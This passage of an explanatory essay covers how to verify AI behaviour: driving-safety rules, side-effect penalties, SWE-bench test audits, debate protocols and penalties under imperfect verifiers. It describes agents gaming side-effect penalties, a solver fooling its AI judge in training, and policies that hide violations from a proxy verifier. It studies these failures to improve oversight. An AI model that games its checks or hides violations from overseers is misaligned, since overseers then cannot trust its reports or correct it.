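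Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that a computer could evaluate them. If they had also required a car to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have had to brake and accelerate at once. A program could then have resolved the conflict only by considering all the cars together.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a computer-checked proof that cars following its rules for driving in a line don't collide. It uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The paper also translates the model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, so the guarantee covers the code as well as the equations.

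All these proofs depend on the assumed values. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8, it stops after 20 metres. The rear car, 40.4 metres behind, could then hit it at about 6 metres per second even though it responded properly. If the rear car allowed for the front car stopping instantly, this would not happen, but the required gap would grow to 65.4 metres and a lane would carry about a third fewer cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, which may differ between robots and human drivers and between dry and icy roads.

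The parameters now hold part of the meaning of "reasonable care", so people can argue about a braking rate instead of a phrase. The rest depends on the choice of rules. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as drawing a line between assertive driving, which is acceptable, and aggressive driving, which is not. It calls these notions social because they depend on what a particular society accepts. It adds that the original RSS paper states its rules in equations of motion rather than formal logic, so one can't derive their logical consequences, and it supplies a logic of obligations and permissions to derive them.

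The formula also needs the true gap and speeds, but a car has only its sensors' estimates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately. They claim that combining sensing systems reduces the recorded driving needed to show that such errors are rare enough from a billion hours to about 100,000.

As a verifier, RSS covers only one kind of harm. It would accept the cars from Section 1 that lock out their passengers and cruise the highway, as long as they keep a safe distance from other vehicles.

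### Attempts to define "no bad side effects"

A more general verifier would flag any needless damage without a list of what the robot might damage. After MIRI's two failed attempts, described in Section 1, other researchers built more careful measures and tested them in small simulated worlds.

In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau, Kumar and colleagues (2018) penalize an agent for making states of the world harder or impossible to reach. The penalty is the average, over all states, of how much harder each is to reach from the current state than from a baseline state.

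Suppose a robot moves between two rooms that contain two vases, each either whole or broken, so there are eight possible states. If travel time doesn't count, breaking one vase makes four of the eight states unreachable, for a penalty of 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking both makes six unreachable, for a penalty of 6/8 = 0.75. A simpler penalty based only on whether the robot could restore the original state would be the same for one broken vase as for two, so after breaking the first, the robot would have no reason to spare the second.

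Choosing the baseline turned out to be harder. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to prevent any change, including changes people want. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer who is about to eat it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes it off the belt.

If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, other people's changes no longer count against the agent. But the agent has an incentive to undo its own good work. In another simulation, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent reduces its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. MIRI's robot, which gains if the cured patient dies anyway, has the same incentive.

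Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the agent has saved the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe, so there is no reward for putting it back. But the agent also loses the incentive to undo the harmful effects of its own earlier actions. Suppose a robot leaves a house by the front door, and the wind will blow a vase over if the door stays open. The penalty can apply to opening the door, but from the next step on, doing nothing means leaving it open, so the robot gets no reward for closing it.

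Relative reachability also requires a comparison over every state, which is far too expensive in a large world. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, use a set of auxiliary goals instead, and the goals can be random. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the score the agent could still achieve on goal i after taking action a in state s. The penalty for an action is

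|Q_1(s, a) − Q_1(s, nothing)| + |Q_2(s, a) − Q_2(s, nothing)| + …,

so the agent pays for any change in what it could achieve, up or down. If one auxiliary goal is to hold the vase and the robot could have scored 0.9 on it, smashing the vase costs 0.9. Gaining abilities costs something too, which discourages the agent from disabling its own off switch.

The penalty depends only on the agent's own abilities, and the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that this leaves a loophole. The agent can build a second machine that does the task by any means and keeps the agent's abilities what they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Once the machine is built, the penalty can be close to zero, however much the rest of the world changes.

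These measures did reduce damage in experiments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later found that using a single random auxiliary goal still avoided many side effects in a larger simulated world. But none of the measures specifies which changes people mind. They penalise curing a disease if the cure changes what the agent can do, and they permit harms that don't. The measures substitute something a program can compute for the missing definition.

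### Tests that accept or reject a bug fix

Fixing a reported bug is a much more modest goal, and software engineers already write verifiers for it. SWE-bench is a set of such tasks from open-source Python projects. An AI model receives a bug report and the project's code, which it must change to fix the bug. The verifier is a set of hidden tests. Some fail until the bug is fixed, while others check that everything else still works. A change counts as correct only if it passes all of them, so the verifier returns 0 or 1, as R_a does.

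The first version had many faulty tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of that set, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

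| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 | 286 |
| Broken, as a share of those reviewed | 59.4% | 70% (agents), 87% (engineers) |
| Broken, as a share of the whole set | at least 16% | 27.4% (agents), 34.1% (engineers) |

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were ones that a strong model often failed. If every other task in SWE-bench Verified were sound, the rate for the whole set would be 16%. The figures for SWE-bench Pro likewise count every unflagged task as sound. A forum post, *swe bench pro is even worse*, reports an audit of the entire Pro set that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", so the two results are compatible.

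In SWE-bench Verified, 35.5% of the audited tasks had tests that required a particular implementation. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out. In one of these, the tests check fixes for three bugs in a mathematical function, but the description mentions only one.

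Such errors are false alarms, in which the verifier rejects acceptable work. An audit of tasks that a model failed will mostly find false alarms, because a test that accepts bad work produces no failure to investigate. The SWE-bench Pro audit looked for both kinds of error, and its reviewers disagreed on how often the verifier misses a violation. The engineers found that tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main problem in 9.4% of the set, while the agents found this in 4.1%.

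Models can pass some tasks that are classed as broken. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which would be impossible if the roughly 30% of tasks that OpenAI estimates are broken rejected every solution. Weak tests account for some of these passes. Memory may account for others, since OpenAI found in the earlier audit that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks judged almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required, from its memory of the project's release notes.

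OpenAI says the errors arose because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, while a verifier has to judge every change anyone might submit. These programmers knew exactly what they wanted, all the relevant facts were in the code, and the tests run quickly. Yet the tests still differed from the goal after three experts had reviewed each task. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro too.

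### Is checking easier than producing?

Many researchers expect verifiers to be feasible because checking work is usually easier than doing it. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, makes the case in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. A team of engineers may need years to build a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that training AI to do a task is easier the more verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions:

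- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking takes seconds
- a computer can check many solutions at once
- the verdict closely tracks quality
- solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed

As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the history of benchmarks contains few tasks that could count against his claim. He also accepts that some solutions are harder to check than to produce. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and it would take years to find out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy, though anyone can propose one in a moment.

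Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. Solutions to competition problems are trivial to check with an answer key, as are programs with good tests. But for R_a, preparing the key or the tests is the hard part, as the SWE-bench audits show.

The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and John Wentworth have argued about how far the principle extends. Its usual formal version concerns NP, a class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that many problems in NP are hard to solve. Wentworth objects that NP contains only problems with easy checks, so the comparison is not evidence about other problems. One problem outside NP is writing a program that stops, which is easy even though no general method can decide whether a given program stops.

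Christiano replies that a customer doesn't need a general method. If somebody delivers a program that can't easily be shown to stop, the customer can send it back and ask for a clearer one. Similarly, a customer can demand a pile of sand that is obviously more than six inches tall instead of measuring a borderline pile to a millionth of an inch. He also argues from everyday experience that checking work is easier than producing it, since reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing it.

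Wentworth answers that reviewing is easy because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. Christiano replies that hardly anyone would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that a decent chance of catching a problem is often enough when delegating work.

Christiano and Wentworth's disagreement comes closest to being testable when they discuss security holes in software. A hole may be very hard to find, but Christiano notes that once somebody points it out, others can usually confirm it, if necessary by attacking the system. AI systems could therefore look for flaws in other systems' work, and people could judge the flaws they report. This is one idea behind the proposals for debate in the next section. Wentworth doubts that a lack of counterexamples means much, because people wouldn't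 notice flaws that are hard to recognise. Christiano thinks one can look for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take an expert 10 or 100 hours to confirm, and says he has not seen any.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that he and Christiano disagree about AI mostly because Christiano thinks verification is "easy" in general. Other participants in the discussion reject this account and read Christiano as claiming only that checking is easier than producing, so both could still be hard.

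The penalty construction needs a sufficiently accurate verifier, however hard the task itself is. Christiano's best examples involve confirming that a violation exists, which requires finding only one flaw. But an exact verifier that returns 1 must be right that there are no flaws at all. Rejecting everything unclear makes this easier, as it does when checking program properties that Rice's theorem shows are undecidable in general, but only in fields where good work can be made clearly good. A programmer can sometimes supply a proof that a program halts, for example, but there is no comparable proof that a diet is healthy.

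### Specifications for advanced AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing safety guarantees on proofs. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. R_a corresponds to the specification rather than the verifier, because the verifier checks a whole system in advance, while R_a judges one trajectory. The guarantee may also be a bound on a probability, like q ≤ δ.

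They don't expect anyone to write down all human values. For a system with a narrow task, a specification that rules out the worst harms could be useful. AI systems could help draft specifications and find proofs, and people would then need to trust only the specification, the world model and a simple program that checks proofs.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that the dangers people worry about most are too complicated to model. Proving that a new DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require a model of human biology far beyond current science and accurate data about the people exposed. A more everyday objection is that stating exactly what a piece of software should do often takes as much work as writing it.

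RSS is a small working example of the scheme, and both sides can cite it as evidence. Its world model is a few equations of motion, its specification is five rules, and a theorem prover has confirmed part of the proof. Engineers can therefore write a useful specification for a machine that acts in public among unpredictable people. But the proof no longer holds if a car brakes harder than the world model allows, even though braking is among the easiest things in the physical world to model.

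The approach probably extends to some tasks more easily than others. For a machine that moves things around or controls a power grid, the worst outcomes involve quantities that engineers already measure and model, so a specification like RSS seems achievable. An assistant that answers any question can do harm through what people believe or do after reading its answer. A specification for it would need a model of those people and an agreed definition of harm, so Dickson's objection is much stronger for this kind of system.

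## Using human judgement as the verifier

People can often recognise a violation that they couldn't have described in advance. Anyone watching the cars in Section 1 lock out their passengers would have objected. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore assume that a person who watches a trajectory in the simulator can tell whether it is acceptable, which they call the human validator assumption. The person's verdict then serves as R_a, so nobody has to program it.

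### How many trajectories a person has to watch

Under this assumption, the 2020 paper gives a simple test for a trained policy. A designer chooses an accepted violation probability δ and a small error probability ν, then runs the policy m times in the simulator, where

m ≥ ln(1/ν)/δ.

If a person accepts every one of these trajectories, the policy is δ-aligned in the simulator with confidence 1 − ν.

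A policy with violation probability q completes one run without a violation with probability 1 − q, and m independent runs with probability (1 − q)^m. Since 1 − x ≤ e^(−x) for every x, this is at most e^(−qm). If q is above δ, then qm is above ln(1/ν), so the policy passes with a probability below ν. The paper misprints the inequality as e^x ≤ 1 − x, which is false for every positive x, but the next step uses the correct version, so the theorem still holds.

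The 3 in Section 4's limit of 3/n comes from ln(1/0.05), which is about 2.996, for 95% confidence. With δ = 0.001, a person has to watch 2,996 trajectories, which takes about 50 hours at one minute each. With δ = 10^−6, they have to watch 2,995,733, which takes about 25 years of full-time work. Raising confidence adds much less work than lowering δ, since going from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many trajectories.

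The test also rejects many acceptable policies, because a single violation is enough to fail. With δ = 0.001, a policy with q = 0.0005 is well within the limit but completes 2,996 runs without a violation only 22% of the time. Even at q = 0.0001, it passes only 74% of the time.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies to a single finished policy. A confidence of 95% means a policy above the limit passes at most 5% of the time. If a designer tests 20 such policies one after another, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. To keep that overall chance to 5%, the designer needs a stricter test with ν = 0.05/20, which takes about 5,992 trajectories per policy.

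Training with the penalised reward is a much longer search of this kind, because the algorithm keeps changing the policy until the verifier accepts it. A final test on fresh trajectories still works if the verdicts are exact, but otherwise training may find policies that the verifier wrongly accepts, as the next section discusses.

The guarantee also covers only the simulator. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues need a simulator because generating test trajectories in the real world could be dangerous. Like the policy in Section 4 that relied on a red line, a policy can pass every simulated test and still cause violations in situations the simulator never produces. They call the simulator "the ceiling" on this kind of learning, and consider human interactions much harder to simulate than a video game. They think a human validator probably exists only for narrowly defined applications.

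### What the judge can't see

Their example of a failure is the chat-bot from Section 5, which makes its users happier by lowering their intelligence. If the simulator has no explicit variable for IQ, a person checking the trajectory won't notice the decline. In the real world, they think it could take a generation for anyone to notice, if anyone ever did. They call this the matrix problem, after the film in which people don't know that their world is an illusion, and leave it to future work.

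Watching more trajectories doesn't help when observers consistently miss the same kind of violation. If they miss half of all violations at random, a designer can compensate by doubling the number of trajectories. But if they accept every trajectory in which people slowly become duller, a chat-bot that has this effect will pass no matter how long the test runs.

The difficulty arises because R_a depends on the full state, while a person's verdict depends only on what that person sees. If two trajectories look the same to the judge but only one is acceptable, the judge must be wrong about one of them. The robot with two valves in Section 2 had the same problem with its own observations.

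Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu studied a version of this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people judge its plans by the camera footage it predicts. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the footage looks fine. But a system that predicts the footage well may have to keep track of the diamond itself, so it may hold the information the judges lack.

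One way to extract this information is to train a "reporter", which reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, and a reporter that predicts what a person watching the footage would answer fits those answers as well as one that translates what the system has inferred about the diamond. Their answers differ only when the footage is misleading, and people can't label those cases. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider many training methods that might favour the translator and describe a way each could fail.

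A working reporter would also help with the chat-bot if the system represents its users' intelligence somewhere. Other proposals try to extend what limited human judgement can verify, without addressing the hidden information.

### Training a model to predict the verdicts

Estimating the score of the overtaking car in Section 4 would take about 10^11 runs at an accident rate of one in a billion, which is more than people can watch. A designer can instead have people judge a sample of trajectories, train a model to predict their verdicts, and let the model judge the rest. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggest doing this when human time is too expensive. Their model would judge debates between AI systems, which they assume are easier to judge than to conduct. It could therefore be less capable than the systems it judges, and would need less training data.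 The designer could measure how often the model agrees with people by showing both the same cases.

This approach assumes that the model's agreement with people carries over to trajectories that nobody has labelled. This is hard to check when violations are rare. At q = 0.001, a sample of 10,000 trajectories contains about ten violations, so the model has very few to learn from. A model that accepts every trajectory would agree with people on 99.9% of the sample but catch no violations. Designers can stage more violations, but only of kinds they have thought of.

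The model also learns the judges' blind spots. If the judges approve of the chat-bot, a model that perfectly predicts their verdicts will predict approval.

### Testing the agent with a few questions

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, try to reduce the number of questions instead. They want something like a driving test that a person could give to any robot to reliably separate aligned robots from misaligned ones. They count a robot as aligned if its policy is optimal, or nearly optimal, under the reward function that describes what the person wants.

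They assume that this reward is a weighted sum of known features of the current state. In one example, a robot crosses an island, and the person's weights are 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for each square of water. The robot uses the same features but has its own weights, and it always acts optimally for those weights.

Each question compares two trajectories. Suppose one route to the goal crosses four ordinary squares, and another crosses one ordinary square and one water square. Without discounting, the person scores the dry route at 50 − 4 = 46 and the wet route at 50 − 51 = −1. A robot that gives water a weight of only −2 scores the wet route at 47, so it prefers that route and fails the test.

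In general, each comparison gives a linear inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy. Brown and colleagues prove that if the weights satisfy a suitable set of these inequalities, every policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the person. Many of the inequalities are redundant, and a standard optimisation method removes them. In the island example, two comparisons are enough.

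The person doesn't have to know the weights, because the method can estimate them from the person's choices between trajectories. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's choices was 72% accurate.

A tester can learn so much from six questions because the assumptions tie the robot's behaviour in every situation to a few weights, so each answer rules out many possible robots. Without such assumptions, a tester can only observe what the robot does, and Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment in that case. For example, a robot that chooses a wrong action once in a thousand times has about a 90% chance of answering all 100 questions in a test correctly.

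They also prove that two queries can verify approximate alignment in infinitely many environments that share one reward function, provided the robot meets the rationality assumption. But each query requires the robot's complete policy, rather than a single answer, in an environment that the tester has specially built.

Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the human and the robot share the same features. If IQ isn't one of those features, no question can detect that a chat-bot lowers it. They reply that a neural network can learn complicated features, that robots can sometimes detect a missing feature, and that an approximate match may be good enough. The pilot result suggests that approximate matches have some value, but a test that is wrong 28% of the time can't certify a violation probability of 0.001. The method also relies on a robot's stated preferences matching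 its behaviour. They would match if the robot were rational, as the method assumes, but a trained neural network may not be.

### Letting two systems argue

Irving and colleagues propose that AI systems should help the judge. Two systems answer a question, such as whether a trajectory is acceptable, and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most useful true information, and training rewards each system for winning.

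In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob advise someone on a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person knew neither fact, but each objection made the next point easier to judge. The researchers hope such exchanges favour honesty because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they regard as an empirical claim.

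A debater also needs evidence to show the judge. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. If a debater warned that the chat-bot was lowering its users' IQ, the judge would still need test results or other evidence to decide whether that was true.

### What perfect debaters could establish

Irving and colleagues study what debate could achieve in principle by replacing the judge with a fast algorithm and giving both debaters unlimited computing power. A judge that only checks a proposed answer can handle problems in NP. They prove that debate with optimal play and enough rounds can handle all of PSPACE, the much larger class from Section 5 that includes planning problems.

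Debate would make the rule "the robot must not flood the room if it could have avoided it" checkable in a deterministic simulation. The debater who says the flood was avoidable has to present a plan. If the plan has 20 steps, the judge simulates it. If it is too long to simulate, the debater states what the world would look like halfway through, and the opponent chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this until a single step remains, so a plan of 2^100 steps takes 100 rounds. If no plan exists, the debater will eventually have to defend an impossible step. The judge can therefore conclude, without checking every possible plan, that the flood was unavoidable.

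Debate could also settle the value of q. Irving and colleagues describe a procedure for counting prime numbers that works equally well for counting violations. Suppose a simulator's randomness comes from 40 coin tosses, giving about 1.1 trillion possible runs. One debater states how many runs are violations and how many of those violations fall in each half of the list of runs. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent points to that half. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after 40 rounds only one run is left for the judge to watch. The sampling theorem needs three million trajectories to show that q is probably below 10^−6, while this procedure would give its exact value.

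Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, show how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a claim depends on about a million logical operations. One debater writes down the result of each operation, and the opponent identifies a wrong result by its number, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits, the disputed result and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. They also show that a similarly small number of bits is enough for every problem that efficient debate can decide.

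Both results require debaters that can work out anything. For instance, the opponent has to know the verdicts on a trillion trajectories to find the wrong half of the list of runs. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as analogies and don't expect real machine learning systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest system can win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One debater writes out a complete argument, the other points to a supposed mistake, and a person judges only that step. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

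The result applies only to arguments that a person with enough time could check from beginning to end. It would make it practical to check every clause of a long contract, or to apply a standard such as "reasonable care" at each step of a million-step record. It wouldn't cover the claim that no plan could have prevented a flood, unless someone can support it with an argument short enough to write out.

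Since people don't always agree, the 2023 paper also covers random judgements. In its example, a system reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and claims that 75% of raters would find a flaw in one study. If the opponent disputes this, raters examine the study, and the system wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. This works only if small errors in such estimates don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. The paper therefore requires that, for some number K, if no estimate is off by more than x, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kx.

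The theorem shows that the number of human judgements doesn't depend on the argument's length, but that number can still be huge. The paper's protocol requires roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step when K = 1, and the number grows with K². (The computer-checked version uses different constants.) The theorem doesn't imply that the protocol is practical.

Writing out the full argument also takes the debaters a lot of work. They could avoid this by splitting a claim into smaller claims and disputing one of them, as in the flood debate, but then a dishonest debater can hide a flaw where nobody can find it. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that x is prime by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and claiming that each range contains none. The opponent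 knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so they will probably dispute a true one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task to estimating the probability that each smaller claim is true. The first debater, called the prover, then picks one claim and states whether the opponent's estimate is too high or too low. The prover's reward depends on how far off the estimate is. If one claim in ten is false and neither side can find it, the opponent, called the estimator, can give each claim a probability of 0.9. The prover will usually pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way one level down, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so the prover gains little by hiding it.

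An estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can provably match any dishonest prover. How much more it needs depends heavily on the number of parts in each split. The bound includes a factor of 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

An honest prover can win only with an argument that isn't too sensitive to errors in any of its parts. The paper measures this sensitivity with a number ρ. If each part is wrong with probability at most x, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρx. When two thirds of studies support a drug, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do. For a claim that is true only if all of its m parts are true, ρ is m.

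This matters for R_a, because "this trajectory is acceptable" often means that nothing went wrong at any point. The 2025 protocol saves effort only when ρ is far below the number of parts, so it helps little if the argument checks one part after another. It works better for questions that people judge by accumulated evidence, such as whether a drug works. If no suitable argument exists, the protocol rejects the prover's claim. A debater defending an acceptable trajectory would then lose, which is a false alarm rather than a missed violation.

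An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability, the property that ρ measures. Three of the authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

### Experiments with debate

In the first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. The debaters couldn't change any pixels, so they could mislead the judge only by choosing unhelpful ones.

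Many later experiments also hid information from the judge, usually a text that only the debaters could read. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey of safety methods, when nothing was hidden, debate did not do significantly better than asking a weak AI judge the question without a debate. Experiments with nothing hidden are more relevant if the judge can see everything but can't understand it.

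*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people. Participants chose between two claims about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, some participants instead questioned a single adviser, which argued for its assigned claim whether or not that claim was true. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the procedure had no effect.

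| Judge and procedure | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.028 |
| One person, single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 | 1.0 |
| Several people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8 | 65.3 | 0.028 |
| One person, debate, then a related question | 50.6 | 58.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9 | 90.4 | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 79.0 | 0.068 |

Debate helped people more than a single adviser did, but they still answered more than 40% of two-choice questions incorrectly. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the p-value of 1.0 doesn't support that claim. The results for AI judges were mixed, and those judges had much less room to improve. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if debaters were trained to win, because these debaters only followed written instructions.

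The gap in ability between judge and debaters also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight methods. Debate did best, but all four worked less often as the supervised system became stronger.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on debates using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The model solved mathematics problems and also played the critic, arguing that the solutions were wrong. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers had them and could measure its mistakes.

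Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the correct answers determined the reward. This gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters in tasks without known answers because nobody can measure accuracy to decide when to stop training.

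These results depended on limiting the length of the critiques. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead systems to exploit the judge unless designers impose a restriction of this kind. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a complicated flaw.

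## What a large penalty does when the verifier makes mistakes

A proxy verifier is a computable stand-in for R_a that can miss violations and raise false alarms. The judge that a model learned to fool in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues was a proxy verifier. Test suites, driving formulas and trained models of human verdicts are too, for the reasons in Section 5.

### What the guarantee still covers

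Suppose a designer subtracts c whenever the proxy objects. For a given policy, let q_rep be the probability that the proxy objects, and let m be the probability of a violation that the proxy misses. The proxy objects to all other violations, which have probability q − m, and false alarms can only add to its objections. So q_rep is at least q − m, which gives

q ≤ q_rep + m.

The derivation in Section 2 never used the fact that the verdicts were correct, so it still limits q_rep. If q*_rep is the lowest objection probability that any available policy achieves, every ε-maximiser of the new reward satisfies

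q ≤ q*_rep + (B + ε)/c + m.

Raising c shrinks only the middle term. With B = 1, ε = 0.01 and c = 1,010,000, that term is one in a million, but m can still be as high as 1.

Three policies show what can go wrong. The first is honest, never commits a violation, and earns a task reward of 0.6. The second commits violations openly and earns 1.0. The third always commits violations that the proxy never detects, and earns 0.9 because hiding them takes some effort.

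| Policy | R | q | Score with the exact verifier | Score with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Open violation | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 − c | 1.0 − c |
| Hidden violation | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 − c | 0.9 |

With the exact verifier, the honest policy gets the highest reward at any penalty weight c above 0.4. With the proxy, the open violation gets the highest reward when c is below 0.1, and the hidden violation does when c is above 0.1. No value of c gives the honest policy the highest reward under the proxy, because the honest policy scores 0.6, the hidden violation scores 0.9, and the penalty changes neither score.

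The penalty does, however, move the optimum from an obvious violation to one that the proxy doesn't detect. The reported violation probability falls from 1 to 0 while the true probability stays at 1, so a designer who looks only at the reports would conclude that the penalty had worked.

### When detection is only probable

One reply is that a large penalty can still deter violations the verifier usually misses, since few are certain to escape notice. In Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime, a would-be offender compares the gain from an offence with the punishment and the chance of conviction, so a severe punishment can make up for a small chance of conviction. An agent that maximises expected reward fits this model well, because it weighs a penalty only by its size multiplied by its probability.

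Let d be the detection rate, the probability that the proxy objects to the hidden violation, and let f be the probability of a false alarm on the honest policy. The hidden violation now scores 0.9 − cd and the honest policy 0.6 − cf. The honest policy wins if

c(d − f) > 0.3.

Suppose the proxy detects only one hidden violation in a thousand, so d = 0.001:

| False-alarm rate f | Weight needed | Honest score at c = 1,000 | Hidden score at c = 1,000 |
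|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c above 300 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 0.0005 | c above 600 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.002 | no c works | −1.4 | −0.1 |

A very weak proxy can therefore deter violations if it almost never flags honest work. In the last row, a larger penalty makes things worse because it lowers the honest policy's reward more than the violator's. This case is plausible because a policy that training has selected for looking acceptable may well be flagged less often than an honest policy that isn't optimized for appearance.

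False alarms also put an upper limit on c if the agent has a way to avoid them. Suppose it can choose to do nothing, which earns 0 and never triggers an objection. With f = 0.0005, the honest policy scores below 0 once c passes 1,200, so the useful range is 600 to 1,200. With f = 0.0008, c must exceed 1,500 to deter the hidden violation, and the honest policy then scores below −0.6. In this example, a useful range exists only if f is below two thirds of d.

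The penalty also has to deter hidden violations during training, when the average score is estimated from a limited number of runs. At c = 600 and f = 0, the hidden violation scores 0.3 on average, well below the honest policy's 0.6. But 999 of every 1,000 hidden runs score 0.9, and the other scores −599.1. The variance is about 360, so estimating the average to within 0.1 takes about 36,000 runs. A batch of 256 hidden runs has a 77% chance of containing no violations that the proxy detects, in which case hiding looks like the better policy.

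### Random errors act like a smaller penalty

The deterrence condition becomes much more useful if d and f are the same for all policies. Suppose the proxy objects to every violation with probability d and to every acceptable trajectory with probability f, regardless of anything else about them. Then q_rep = f + (d − f)q, and the expected penalised reward is

E_π[R] − cf − c(d − f)q.

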